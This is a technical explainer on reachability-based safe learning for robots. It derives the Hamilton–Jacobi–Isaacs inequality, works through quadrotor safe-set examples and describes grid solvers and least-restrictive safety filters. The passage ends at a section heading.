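# Reachability-based safe learning and motion planning for robots and vehicles

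## What the safety guarantee promises and what it assumes

Reachability analysis is a control engineering method that uses a mathematical model of a moving machine to compute which states the machine can reach and from which of them it can still avoid a failure. Engineers have used it to detect conflicts between aircraft and to analyse automatic landings. Reachability-based safe learning applies it to robots whose controllers are still learning. Before the robot moves, the engineer computes the set of states from which the robot can always avoid a failure. Inside that set, the learning controller, or a fast unverified planner, can issue any command. At the edge, a second controller produced by the same computation takes over.

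A safety guarantee is useful, for example, when a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learns to hold its height by reinforcement learning, trying commands and favouring those that score well. Its first commands are close to arbitrary, and a second or two of bad ones can crash it before it has learned anything useful. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, blamed this risk for the scarcity of reinforcement learning on real hardware.

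Experimenters who let real machines learn mostly limited the harm a failure could do. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues mention a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor inside a safety net. These precautions are poorly suited to a robot working in an ordinary building. Training in simulation first shortens the dangerous period but does not remove the danger, because small differences between the simulator and the real vehicle can make a trained neural network perform badly.

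Reachability guarantees that the robot never fails, whatever the learner commands, provided that the model of the robot is right, disturbances stay within the bound the designer assumed, and the robot starts from a safe state. The guarantee holds even if nobody understands the learner, but it no longer applies if any of these conditions is false.

### A quadrotor between floor and ceiling

Fisac and colleagues tested their framework on a quadrotor flying vertically in a room, an example simple enough to define all the terms. The *state* is the list of numbers that determines how the robot will move next, given its inputs. In this example, the numbers are altitude and vertical speed. A separate on-board controller handled tilt and sideways motion. Altitude alone is not enough, since a quadrotor one metre up is fine if it is hovering but probably not if it is descending at five metres per second.

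The *control* is the thrust command u, from 0 for motors off to 1 for full power. The *disturbance* d is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as a gust or an error in the model. The model then reads

vertical acceleration = k·u − 9.8 + c + d (in m/s²),

where k and c are constants that the team measured by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The *disturbance bound* is the set of values that d is assumed never to leave. In the first experiment it was ±1.5 m/s² at every state. The *constraint set* contains the states that are not themselves failures, here all altitudes from 0 to 2.8 metres.

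The *safe set* is smaller than the constraint set. It contains every state from which some control can keep the robot within the constraint set for ever, whatever the bounded disturbance does. Suppose a quadrotor's full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s² in still air, and the worst disturbance reduces this to 3.5 m/s². Falling at speed v, it then needs v²/(2 × 3.5) metres to stop, which is 0.57 metres at 2 m/s. If it is falling at 2 m/s half a metre above the ground, it is within the constraint set, since it has hit nothing, but outside the safe set. It would stop in 0.4 metres in still air, but it would hit the ground under the worst disturbance. The same reasoning applies below the ceiling, where the quadrotor turns its motors off and gravity slows it.

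The calculation treats the wind as an opponent that always pushes the wrong way. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a guarantee has to cover every disturbance the bound allows, including the worst one for the chosen control. Nobody believes the wind reacts to the controller.

A *safety filter* is a supervisor that passes on the learning controller's command when it is safe and replaces or alters it otherwise. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists Hamilton–Jacobi reachability (the method in this example), control barrier functions, model predictive control and Lyapunov methods as ways to build one. If the safe set is known, the filter needs to impose the safe command only at the set's boundary, because the state changes continuously and the vehicle cannot leave the set without crossing it. For the quadrotor close to the floor, that command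 is full thrust. In the interior the filter can pass any command, so the safety argument does not depend on how the learning controller behaves.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the same idea in terms of single actions. Its "perfect" filter always outputs an action that keeps the next state in the safe set, and it leaves already safe actions unchanged. The paper proves that such a filter keeps the robot in the safe set for any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces during training.

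The filter's guarantee covers every run on which its assumptions hold, so it is stronger than most guarantees in the safe reinforcement learning literature. The usual formulation there limits the *expected* total penalty for failures, and a learner can stay within that limit and still crash badly on rare occasions.

### Backward and forward reachable sets

The complement of the safe set is the *backward reachable set*, the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. It is called backward because the computation starts from the failures and works back in time. In air traffic control, for example, a failure is two aircraft coming within five nautical miles of each other. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005) that the backward reachable set around an aircraft extends many miles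 ahead of it and hardly at all behind, because aircraft always fly forward.

In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) warn against confusing three facts about this set. Inside the set, the worst disturbance can cause a failure whatever control the robot applies. Outside it, some control keeps the robot safe over the computation's time horizon. On the boundary, the robot must apply a suitable control immediately, or the disturbance can push it into the set.

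A *forward reachable set* contains all the states the robot may reach from a given start. If the set contains no failure states, the robot is safe whatever its inputs, so the set is useful for checking a fixed controller or a finished plan. It does not show whether a robot in difficulty can still avoid failure. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* examined whether a modified forward set could show this, and proved that the natural candidate gives no information.

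His example is a vehicle that moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at any speed up to 1. It starts somewhere between positions 0 and 2, at a height between −2 and 2. An obstacle fills positions 5 to 7 and heights −4 to 4. A vehicle that starts at position 2 and height 0 is certain to collide, because it reaches the obstacle after 3 units of time and can climb or descend at most 3 by then, but it would need to move more than 4 to clear the obstacle.

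The candidate forward set contains the points that, for every choice of steering, some vehicle from the starting region passes through. It shrinks to nothing by position 4, so it never touches the obstacle, and an engineer who relied on it would wrongly call the arrangement safe. With a taller starting region and a shorter obstacle, the engineer would wrongly call a safe arrangement unsafe. The backward computation gets both cases right. For the tall obstacle, it produces a triangle that extends back to position 1 and overlaps the starting region, which correctly shows that the arrangement is unsafe.

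The literature also distinguishes a reachable *set*, which covers arrival at exactly one given time, from a reachable *tube*, which covers arrival at any time up to then. Safety analysis needs the tube because a check at a single instant can miss a vehicle that has already passed through the obstacle. Many authors, including Mitchell and colleagues, still loosely call the tube a "backward reachable set".

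### What has to be true

The disturbance bound is the weakest of the conditions. Fisac and colleagues showed this by turning on a fan under a quadrotor. The assumed bound of ±2 m/s² amply covered the model's ordinary errors, but with the safety controller running and nothing checking the bound, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground. The theorem was still true, but it no longer applied because the fan had pushed the disturbance past the assumed bound.

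The obvious remedy is to widen the bound, but this leaves the learner less space to learn in. In the invented example above, raising the bound from 1.5 to 3 m/s² increases the distance needed to stop from a speed of 2 m/s to 1 metre, in a room 2.8 metres high. With a bound above 5 m/s², full thrust might not be enough even to hover, and the safe set would be empty. If the designer chooses a smaller bound to give the learner more space, the wind may exceed it, and the guarantee would then not apply.

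Fisac and colleagues proved that the safety controller can keep a vehicle safe even if the disturbance bound doesn't hold everywhere. The *value function* gives, for each state, the smallest margin to failure that the vehicle would reach under the best control and the worst disturbance. Its contour lines divide the safe set into nested layers. If the bound holds at every state along one of these contours, the controller can keep a vehicle that starts inside that contour from crossing it.

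Other conditions get less attention. Oh and colleagues explicitly assume that every training run starts inside the safe set and that the system's behaviour does not change over time. Fisac and colleagues assume that the controller knows the full state, which a motion-capture system supplied in their laboratory. The constraint set must also include every failure that matters. If it covers only the floor and ceiling, the guarantee does not rule out hitting a wall. The computed set is also an approximation. The algorithm of Mitchell and colleagues is designed to be as accurate as possible, but its error may fall on either side, so a state just inside the computed edge could actually be just outside the true one. In their test case the largest error was about one cell of the computing grid, which suggests keeping a margin of at least that size.

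A guarantee can also go out of date. Engineers have usually computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and then looked up values in flight. Weekly and Bayen argue that a robot in unfamiliar surroundings does not know its disturbances, obstacles or even its own dynamics in advance, so the stored set may no longer match its situation. They instead recompute the set during operation, and their solver produces a standard three-variable set in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card.

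### Three demands on a safe learning framework

Fisac and colleagues set out three properties that any general framework for safe learning ought to have:

- *High confidence*: it keeps the system safe with high probability, given what is known about the system and its surroundings.
- *Modularity*: it works with an arbitrary learning algorithm, without changes to that algorithm.
- *Minimal intervention*: it interferes only when safety strictly requires it, and hands control back as soon as possible.

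Earlier methods tended to sacrifice either safety guarantees or the learner's freedom. One approach let the learner choose only among controllers that an engineer had already designed, which gave solid guarantees but left little to learn. Another reduced the learner's reward according to the risk of reaching an error state, which put few limits on the learner but provided no safety guarantee.

A reachability filter is almost automatically modular, since it uses only the state and the proposed command. High confidence is harder to achieve. The theorem's guarantee is absolute, but the requirement is stated as a probability because a bound estimated from flight data is only probably correct. High confidence also conflicts with minimal intervention, because a filter that acts only at the very edge of the safe set has no margin if the model is wrong there. Fisac and colleagues therefore accept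 some extra interference and let the safety controller intervene early when measurements cast doubt on the bound.

### Origins

The mathematics comes from the theory of differential games, in which two players steer one moving system towards opposing goals. Rufus Isaacs, whose book *Differential Games* appeared in the 1960s, used it to find the regions from which a pursuer can catch an evader. Around 2000, control engineers began to treat safety as such a game, with the controller as evader and the disturbance as pursuer. Their first equations were hard to solve on a computer, and a later version that computers could solve gave wrong answers for some problems.

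Mitchell and colleagues removed both difficulties in 2005. They proved that the solution of a particular partial differential equation describes the backward reachable set exactly, and they released software to approximate it. They also tested the method on about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California, where it detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The computation was fast enough for interactive work with up to three state variables, but slow with four or five. Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues applied the same kind of computation to a simplified model of a DC-9 airliner landing, through descent, flare and touchdown.

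In the 2013 thesis, Gillula wrapped the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm inside a controller based on reachability analysis. In one test, a quadrotor was given only bounds on a ground vehicle's dynamics and had to keep the vehicle in view at all times while building a model of how it moved. In another, a quadrotor learned to control its altitude, the task that Fisac and colleagues later took up.

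### The designer's order of work

Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the core of the method as a fixed sequence: choose a score for trajectories, compute the value function, derive a controller from it. Staying clear of failure is one of five standard tasks that fit this sequence. For a robot that learns, there is work to do before and after:

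1. Write a model with as few state variables as the task allows, because the cost of the computation grows exponentially with their number. Whatever the model leaves out goes into the disturbance.
2. Choose the disturbance bound, from measurements if there are any and cautiously if there are none.
3. Mark out the constraint set, and score each trajectory by its worst moment, for example its closest approach to floor or ceiling. An average would let a long safe flight make up for a crash.
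4. Compute the value function by solving the differential equation. The states where it is zero or more form the safe set, and its slope tells the safety controller which way to push.
5. Put the filter between the learner and the motors, and start the robot inside the safe set.
6. During operation, compare the measured disturbances with the bound. If they disagree, fall back on the safety controller, revise the bound and return to step 4.

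## Computing the safe set as a game against the worst disturbance

Testing disturbances one by one cannot establish the safe set, because a gust can vary over time in infinitely many ways. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead solves a differential equation for the value function. The vertical quadrotor has only two state variables, so one can solve its equation by hand and compare the answer with ordinary braking distances.

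### Setting up the game

The model of the robot has the form

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control and d the disturbance. For the quadrotor, x consists of the height h and the vertical speed v, positive upwards. Height changes at the rate v, and the thrust model given earlier supplies the rate of change of v. The theory requires u and d to come from closed, bounded sets. It also requires f to vary regularly enough that a starting state and the two input histories determine exactly one motion.

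The next step is to define a function l(x) that is zero or positive in the constraint set and negative in the failure set. Fisac and colleagues point out that such a function always exists, because l can be the distance to the edge of the constraint set, with a negative sign on the failure side. For a room 2.8 metres high, l is the smaller of h and 2.8 − h. The safe set depends only on the sign of l, so the designer may rescale l freely. Rescaling does change the magnitude of l, which matters if one function combines limits in different units, such as metres of height and degrees of tilt.

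A flight's score is the lowest l it reaches, and the value V(x) is the score of a flight from x under the best control and the worst disturbance. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a "game of kind", with a yes-or-no outcome, into a "game of degree", with a numerical one. The number is easier to work with because it changes gradually across the edge of the safe set and has a slope.

The definition must also specify what information each side has. In the standard formulation, the disturbance at any instant may depend on the control at that instant but not on later control, so if two control histories agree up to some time, the disturbances that respond to them must also agree up to that time. Control theorists call such a rule a *non-anticipative strategy*. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, explains that this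 is the cautious choice because a guarantee that holds against a disturbance with this much information also holds against any disturbance with less.

This advantage sometimes decides the game. Suppose a boat's rudder can only be hard left or hard right, and a fault can reverse its effect. The boat always turns the wrong way if the fault can depend on the rudder command, and always turns the right way if the command can depend on the fault. The order makes no difference for the quadrotor because thrust and disturbance are separate terms that add, so near the floor the worst gust is downward at every thrust setting. Fisac and colleagues also assume this separation, which makes the value of the game the same whichever side has the advantage.

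### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality

Consider a game that starts in state x at time t and ends at a fixed time T, and call its value V(x, t). Now split off a short first step of length δ. The lowest margin of the whole flight is either the margin now or the lowest margin in the rest of the flight, whichever is smaller. So, approximately,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d of V(x + δ·f(x, u, d), t + δ) }

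*Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) proves an exact version of this splitting rule, with the signs reversed, for games that combine a target with an obstacle.

If δ is small, the later value equals V(x, t) plus δ times the rate at which V changes along the motion. That rate is ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f, where ∇V, the gradient, lists the slope of V in each state variable. The product ∇V·f multiplies each slope by the rate of change of its variable and adds up the results. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dropping the factor δ leaves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*:

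0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }

with V(x, T) = l(x).

The *margin term*, l − V, is how much margin the vehicle still stands to lose. It cannot be negative, since the lowest margin of a flight is never more than the present one. The *rate term*, everything after the comma, is the rate at which V changes when both sides play their best. The smaller of the two terms must be zero. If the worst moment lies ahead, l is greater than V, so the rate term must be zero and V stays constant until that moment. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the rate term may be positive, as it is for a quadrotor just above the floor and climbing. The end condition sets V equal to l because, with no time left, only the present margin counts.

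Some authors write the problem as an ordinary equation instead:

∂V/∂t = −min{ 0, max over u, min over d of ∇V·f }

Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues use this form in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, an earlier paper from the same group as Fisac's. The zero stops V from rising again as the calculation works backwards in time, so the calculation keeps any low margin it finds. According to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), the two forms are equivalent if the calculation starts from the constraint function l.

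The value function usually has kinks, where its slope is undefined. The quadrotor's has one wherever the floor and the ceiling are equally dangerous. Mathematicians therefore use *viscosity solutions*. At a kink, they test the equation on smooth functions that touch V from above or below. Hirsch and colleagues proved that under this definition the value function is the equation's only continuous solution, even if the constraints move with time.

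#### Why the solution settles

A longer game gives the disturbance more time to cause a failure, so V can only fall or stay the same as the horizon T − t grows. Inside the safe set, V cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a fixed value there.

In the earlier example, the quadrotor is half a metre above the floor, falling at 2 m/s, and brakes at 3.5 m/s² against the worst disturbance. V is 0.50 metres with a horizon of zero, 0.32 with 0.1 seconds, 0.06 with 0.3 seconds, and −0.07 with 0.57 seconds. By then the modelled vehicle has come to rest just below the floor, so a longer horizon does not change V. Stopping the calculation at 0.3 seconds would have wrongly classed this state as safe. The longest braking manoeuvre from any safe state in this room takes about 1.3 seconds, so a horizon of that length is enough.

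Once V has converged, ∂V/∂t is zero and time drops out of the inequality. Derajić warns that the remaining equation also has uninformative constant solutions. If V is the same everywhere, its slopes and the rate term are zero, so any constant below the lowest value of l satisfies the equation. Solvers avoid these solutions by starting from V = l and working backwards until V stops changing. Another remedy is to add a discount term proportional to V. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) proves that such a term leaves exactly one solution to the closely related equation for forward reachable tubes.

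#### Reading the safe control off the gradient

The optimal safe control is the u that achieves the maximum in the rate term:

κ*(x) = the u that maximises the minimum over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d)

The quadrotor's thrust affects only its vertical speed, so the safe control depends only on the slope of V in v. It is full thrust where V increases with upward speed and motors off where V decreases. If the slope is zero, as it is for a vehicle already climbing away from the floor, every thrust changes V at the same rate and the designer can choose any of them.

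### Solving the quadrotor by hand

With the same illustrative thrust and a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², the quadrotor needs v²/(2 × 3.5), or v²/7, metres to stop a fall at speed v. Its lowest height is therefore h − v²/7 if it is falling, and h if it is not. Derajić derives a similar formula for a robot driving towards a wall, where the value is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance.

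Near the ceiling, the quadrotor turns its motors off. With an upward disturbance of 1.5 m/s², gravity's 9.8 m/s² is reduced to a net downward acceleration of 8.3 m/s², so a quadrotor climbing at 2 m/s rises another 4/(2 × 8.3) = 0.24 metres before it stops. For a quadrotor at height h, the smallest clearance below the 2.8-metre ceiling is 2.8 − h − v²/16.6 if it is climbing at speed v, and 2.8 − h otherwise.

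V is the smaller of the floor margin and the ceiling margin. It is easy to check this against the inequality. For a falling vehicle whose nearer danger is the floor, V = h − v²/7. Its slope in height is 1, and its slope in speed is −2v/7, which is positive because v is negative. The safe control is therefore full thrust and the worst disturbance is −1.5, and the rate term comes to

1·v + (−2v/7)·3.5 = v − v = 0

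The margin term is the braking distance v²/7, which is positive. The smaller of the two is zero, as the inequality requires.

A plot of the safe set has vertical speed on the horizontal axis, with descent on the left, and height on the vertical axis. On the climbing side, the floor forms the lower edge from zero speed to 6.8 m/s, and a curve runs from there up to the ceiling at zero speed. On the descending side, the ceiling forms the upper edge from zero speed to 4.4 m/s, and a curve runs from there down to the floor at zero speed. The set extends further on the climbing side because gravity slows a climb more strongly than the motors can slow a fall.

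A larger disturbance bound pulls both curves inwards:

| Disturbance bound (m/s²) | Height lost in stopping a 2 m/s fall | Fastest safe descent at the ceiling | Fastest safe climb at the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 m | 5.3 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| ±1.5 | 0.57 m | 4.4 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| ±3 | 1.00 m | 3.3 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| ±4.5 | 4.00 m | 1.7 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
| ±5 | cannot stop | 0 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
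| above ±5 | no safe state | no safe state | no safe state |

When the disturbance bound is exactly ±5, the quadrotor can still hold its height but can no longer stop a descent, and the safe set has a little under half the area it had at ±1.5. At any larger bound the set abruptly disappears, because the worst disturbance eventually brings down even a fast-climbing quadrotor.

With a bound of 5.01, a quadrotor hovering in the middle of the room would take about 17 seconds to sink to the floor, so a calculation with a horizon of a few seconds would produce a large safe set where there is none. A sign of this error is that the values keep falling, however slowly, as the horizon grows.

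### Keeping the vehicle inside a layer

In the quadrotor's room, the safe set consists of nested layers. The states with V ≥ 0.5, for example, are exactly the safe set of a room with the floor raised and the ceiling lowered by half a metre each. The innermost layer is a single state, hovering at 1.4 metres.

Each of these layers is a set that the controller can defend. For any α of zero or more, a vehicle that starts with V ≥ α can keep V ≥ α for ever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. Akametalu and colleagues and later Fisac and colleagues proved this in a few lines. Once V has settled, the inequality reads

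0 = min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u, min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }

If the smaller of two numbers is zero, neither is negative. So the largest rate that the control can secure is at least zero, which means that at every state there is a control u* with

∇V·f(x, u*, d) ≥ 0 for every d within the bound.

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. Under u*, V never decreases, so a vehicle that starts with V ≥ α keeps V ≥ α. Because l is never less than V, the vehicle's margin to failure, l, also stays at or above α.

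The proof uses the slopes of V, which do not exist at kinks. V has slopes almost everywhere, and the published proofs rely on that, but a vehicle could in principle travel along a kink. An argument from the definition of V covers this case, at least in outline. Suppose the vehicle starts with V ≥ α and the controller acts optimally, but the disturbance still brings the vehicle to a state where V is below α. From there the disturbance could force the margin below α. The flight would then score less than α, contradicting V ≥ α at the start.

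When α = 0, the layer is the safe set. No larger set is safe, because wherever V is negative, for every control there is a disturbance that leads to failure.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Most realistic models have no solution that one can write down, so a computer approximates V at the points of a rectangular grid. Every point starts with the value l. In Derajić's account, each step backwards in time then consists of two operations:

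1. Estimate the slopes of V from neighbouring points, find the best control and the worst disturbance at each point, and add Δt·(max over u, min over d of ∇V·f) to the stored value.
2. If the result is greater than l, replace it with l.

The program repeats these steps until the table changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

The effect of braking enters the table one time step at a time. An example is the grid point at a height of half a metre and a 2 m/s fall, with steps of 0.05 seconds. At the start V = h, so the slope is 1 in height and 0 in speed. Thrust therefore has no effect yet, the rate is −2, and the value drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The value drops more at points with faster descents, so V now has a slope of 0.05 in speed. At the next step full thrust contributes 0.05 × 3.5, the rate becomes −1.825, and the value drops to 0.31, compared with 0.30 without thrust.

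Real solvers use more careful arithmetic, mainly because of the kinks. Weekly and Bayen describe the standard methods. A "weighted essentially non-oscillatory" scheme estimates each slope from six neighbouring cells and gives little weight to estimates that straddle a kink. The Lax–Friedrichs method adds a little smoothing to keep the calculation stable, and a third-order Runge–Kutta method builds each time step from three trial updates. Each time step must be short enough that nothing crosses more than three quarters of a grid cell. With 101 heights in the quadrotor's room and speeds up to 8 m/s, a step can last about 2.6 milliseconds, so it takes roughly 500 steps to cover the 1.3 seconds the set takes to settle.

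Fisac and colleagues used the same ingredients in 2017, through Ian Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox for MATLAB. They stored the value function and the safe control as look-up tables, which the controller could read in constant time during flight. For the quadrotor, a table on a 101 by 101 grid has about 10,000 entries, but each additional state variable multiplies that number by about a hundred.

The Level Set Toolbox is still in use, along with helperOC, a MATLAB layer on top of it, and BEACLS, a C++ version for GPUs. OptimizedDP runs in parallel on CPU cores. Weekly and Bayen treat hj_reachability, a Python library from Stanford, as the current reference implementation. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) introduced another Python package for GPUs, which uses much the same numerical methods. Weekly and Bayen's own solver handles two to four state variables. On a two-variable benchmark with the same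 structure as the vertical quadrotor, it took about 9 milliseconds in double precision, compared with 29 for hj_reachability on the same GPU. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable and 220 milliseconds with 51.

The solvers have become fast, but their accuracy still needs checking. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that grid solutions become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero. For one family of simple schemes, a classical theorem bounds the error in proportion to the square root of the time step, so halving the guaranteed error requires a time step one quarter as long. The high-order schemes in most toolboxes are usually more accurate in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

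Weekly and Bayen's comparison shows how much solver settings can matter. On a three-variable pursuit problem, their solver and hj_reachability differed by four unsafe cells out of about 11,200. On a four-variable problem with default settings, their solver's unsafe set was more than 7 per cent smaller than hj_reachability's. Most of the gap came from how the programs treated the outer edge of the grid, and the rest from the amount of smoothing. When both settings matched, the difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with a finer grid, a wider grid and different smoothing, and treating any part of the boundary that moves as unreliable.

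### Reaching a target as well as avoiding failure

A robot usually has to reach a goal as well as avoid failure. The five standard tasks in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability are to be in a given set at the final time, to reach a target by then, to avoid failure throughout, and to do either of the first two while avoiding failure. Researchers had developed the theory for these tasks separately, under different technical assumptions. Hirsch and colleagues combined them in 2026 into one *generalized reach-avoid* task. In this task, the robot must either reach a target by time T or be in a terminal set at time T, and it must respect the constraints until it does either.

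Let q be the constraint margin (the role of l so far), let r be positive inside the target, and let g be positive inside the terminal set. The value function then satisfies

0 = min{ q − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V·f } }

with V = min{ q, max{ r, g } } at time T. If there is no target, r is minus infinity everywhere and the inner maximum reduces to the rate term. If g is also at least as large as q at the final time, the end condition becomes V = q, and the result is the safety inequality derived above. Setting q to plus infinity and g no larger than r gives the pure reaching task instead. With the same g and a finite q, the equation describes reaching a target while avoiding failure.

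Solving the two halves of the task separately and taking the larger value at each state is simpler but can give the wrong answer. In Hirsch and colleagues' counterexample, a point moves along a line at speed u + d, with u between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. It starts at −2 and has four units of time either to enter the interval from −1 to 1 or to finish below 1. A constant disturbance of −1 cancels even the largest u, so the point never enters the interval. A constant disturbance of +1 carries it to 2 or beyond, so it does not finish below 1. Considered separately, each goal is therefore unachievable in the worst case, but the point always achieves at least one of them because it cannot finish at 1 or above without passing through the interval.

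Combining safety problems carries the opposite risk. A car may be able to avoid one obstacle by swerving left and another by swerving right, yet be unable to avoid both. Taking the smaller of the two values would make the car look safe. This shortcut gave the correct answer for the quadrotor only because the same action, coming to rest, protects it from both the floor and the ceiling.

The terminal function g also lets a designer compute a long mission in stages. Suppose the quadrotor has to stay between floor and ceiling for a minute and then reach a landing pad. The designer solves the landing first, then uses the resulting value function as g for the preceding minute of flight. Hirsch and colleagues proved that this gives the exact value for the whole mission. The same method works if the dynamics change abruptly at a known time, for example when a vehicle drops its load.

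## Letting a controller learn inside the safe set

With the value function V and the safe control κ* stored in a table, the safety filter needs only one rule. Let κ_L(x) be the command that the learning controller proposes in state x. The motors then receive

κ(x) = κ_L(x) if V(x) > 0, and κ*(x) otherwise.

Engineers call this *least-restrictive control* because the filter overrides the learner only at the edge of the safe set. V cannot become negative without first reaching zero, where κ* keeps it from falling further under any disturbance within the bound.

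This holds for any κ_L, even one that always proposes the command most likely to cause a crash. An engineer can also replace the learner without repeating the safety calculation.

A digital controller reads the state at intervals, however, so it may detect the edge of the safe set slightly too late. Suppose the quadrotor of the earlier examples is falling at 2 m/s with its motors off, against the worst downward disturbance. V then drops by almost 9 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. At that speed, a filter that checks the state 100 times a second should switch when V is about 0.1 metres, and earlier if its commands reach the motors with a delay. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (Hu, Siu and Chen, 2026) describes switching at a threshold as the usual practice. With a threshold of 0.1 metres, the learner loses 10 centimetres of room at both the floor and the ceiling.

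### Keeping a ground vehicle in view

Gillula called combining a learner with such a filter *guaranteed safe online learning via reachability*. The thesis applies it to a simulated inverted pendulum and then, on real hardware, to the quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. Gillula and Claire Tomlin published the quadrotor experiment in 2012.

The vehicle's movements are the disturbance in this game. Only relative motion matters, so in one horizontal direction the state consists of the offset r between quadrotor and vehicle and the relative speed w:

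ṙ = w, ẇ = a_q − a_v

Here a_q is the quadrotor's acceleration, which the controller chooses, and a_v is the vehicle's. A camera that points straight down from height h and sees an angle θ to each side covers a circle of radius h·tan θ on the ground. The constraint is therefore |r| ≤ h·tan θ, and violating it means the camera loses sight of the vehicle.

This example uses invented numbers to find the edge of the safe set. At a height of 2 metres, a camera half-angle of 30° gives a view radius of 1.15 metres. Suppose the quadrotor and ground vehicle are drifting apart at 1.5 m/s, and can accelerate at 3 m/s² and 1 m/s² respectively. In the worst case the vehicle accelerates away, leaving a net 2 m/s² to stop the drift. Stopping then takes 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 metres, so the filter must take over when the offset reaches 0.59 metres, about halfway to the edge of the picture.

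This calculation assumes that the camera stays level. A quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, and accelerating at 3 m/s² requires a tilt of about 17°. If the camera is bolted to the frame, the tilt swings its view away from the ground vehicle, and the camera sees only 0.46 metres past the point directly below it on the vehicle's side. The engineer would then have to include the tilt in the state and in the constraint.

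Flying higher widens the view but makes the measurements coarser. The table repeats the example at four heights, for a camera with 640 pixels across the picture:

| Height | View radius | Offset at which the filter takes over (1.5 m/s drift) | Ground covered by one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 0.58 m | 0.01 m | 1.8 mm |
| 2 m | 1.15 m | 0.59 m | 3.6 mm |
| 3 m | 1.73 m | 1.17 m | 5.4 mm |
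| 4 m | 2.31 m | 1.75 m | 7.2 mm |

In this model V increases with height, so a controller optimised only for safety would climb as high as it could and get poor data, while one optimised only for learning would descend until the ground vehicle could slip out of view. The filter lets the quadrotor descend to about 0.97 metres during a 1.5 m/s drift if the ground vehicle is in the centre of the picture, and lower if the drift is slower.

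The real experiment involved the same conflict, since hovering higher was safer but gave the learner less information, according to Xiao (2016) in *A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control*. Gillula and Tomlin compared their combined method with safety-only and learning-only controllers. Xiao reports that the combined method kept the safety-only controller's guarantee while still learning how the target moved. The review also compares these two methods' errors in predicting the target's velocity, but its text does not give the size of the difference.

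The guarantee depended only on the assumed limits on the ground vehicle's motion, not on the learned model. A bad prediction could therefore send the quadrotor to an unhelpful position, but not to one from which it could lose the target. Yi, Liu and colleagues address a similar task without satellite navigation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Visual Servoing Control for Quadrotors Tracking Unknown Ground Vehicles*. They add an observer, an algorithm that estimates the motion the quadrotor cannot measure directly.

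### Learning to fly from zero gains

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on a quadrotor that had to switch abruptly between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. The learning controller computed thrust as a weighted sum of quantities such as height error and vertical speed, with separate weights, or gains, for ascent and descent. The team set every weight to zero, so the controller began with no ability. A policy-gradient algorithm then tuned the weights during flight, shifting them in whatever direction appeared to improve the score. The team computed the safe set in advance with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and left it unchanged throughout the flight.

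With zero weights, the learner commanded zero thrust, so the quadrotor went into free fall from its mid-air start. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle slowed down and hovered slightly above the floor. The learner regained control briefly, with little success at first, and the filter kept intervening. At about 40 seconds, the learner made the quadrotor climb towards its reference height. The learner then kept control for longer, which sped up the learning. By 60 seconds, the vehicle was roughly following the reference, and the filter intervened only during fast descents. Slides by Akametalu (2017) plot about 140 seconds of such a flight.

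The filter has little time to act. With the illustrative thrust figures from the earlier examples, a quadrotor that drops from 1.5 metres in still air reaches the edge of the safe set after 0.28 seconds, when it is at 1.1 metres and falling at 2.8 m/s.

Fisac and colleagues found it remarkable that the quadrotor became competent from such a poor start without ever crashing. They did not claim that it tracked the reference especially well, and the test was limited to vertical motion. *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* (Gillula and Tomlin, 2012) reports an earlier experiment on altitude control, in which reinforcement learning on the real vehicle produced a controller that outperformed the researchers' own hand-tuned one while keeping the vehicle safe. That version of the method also revised the disturbance bound during flight.

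### Why learning stalls at the edge

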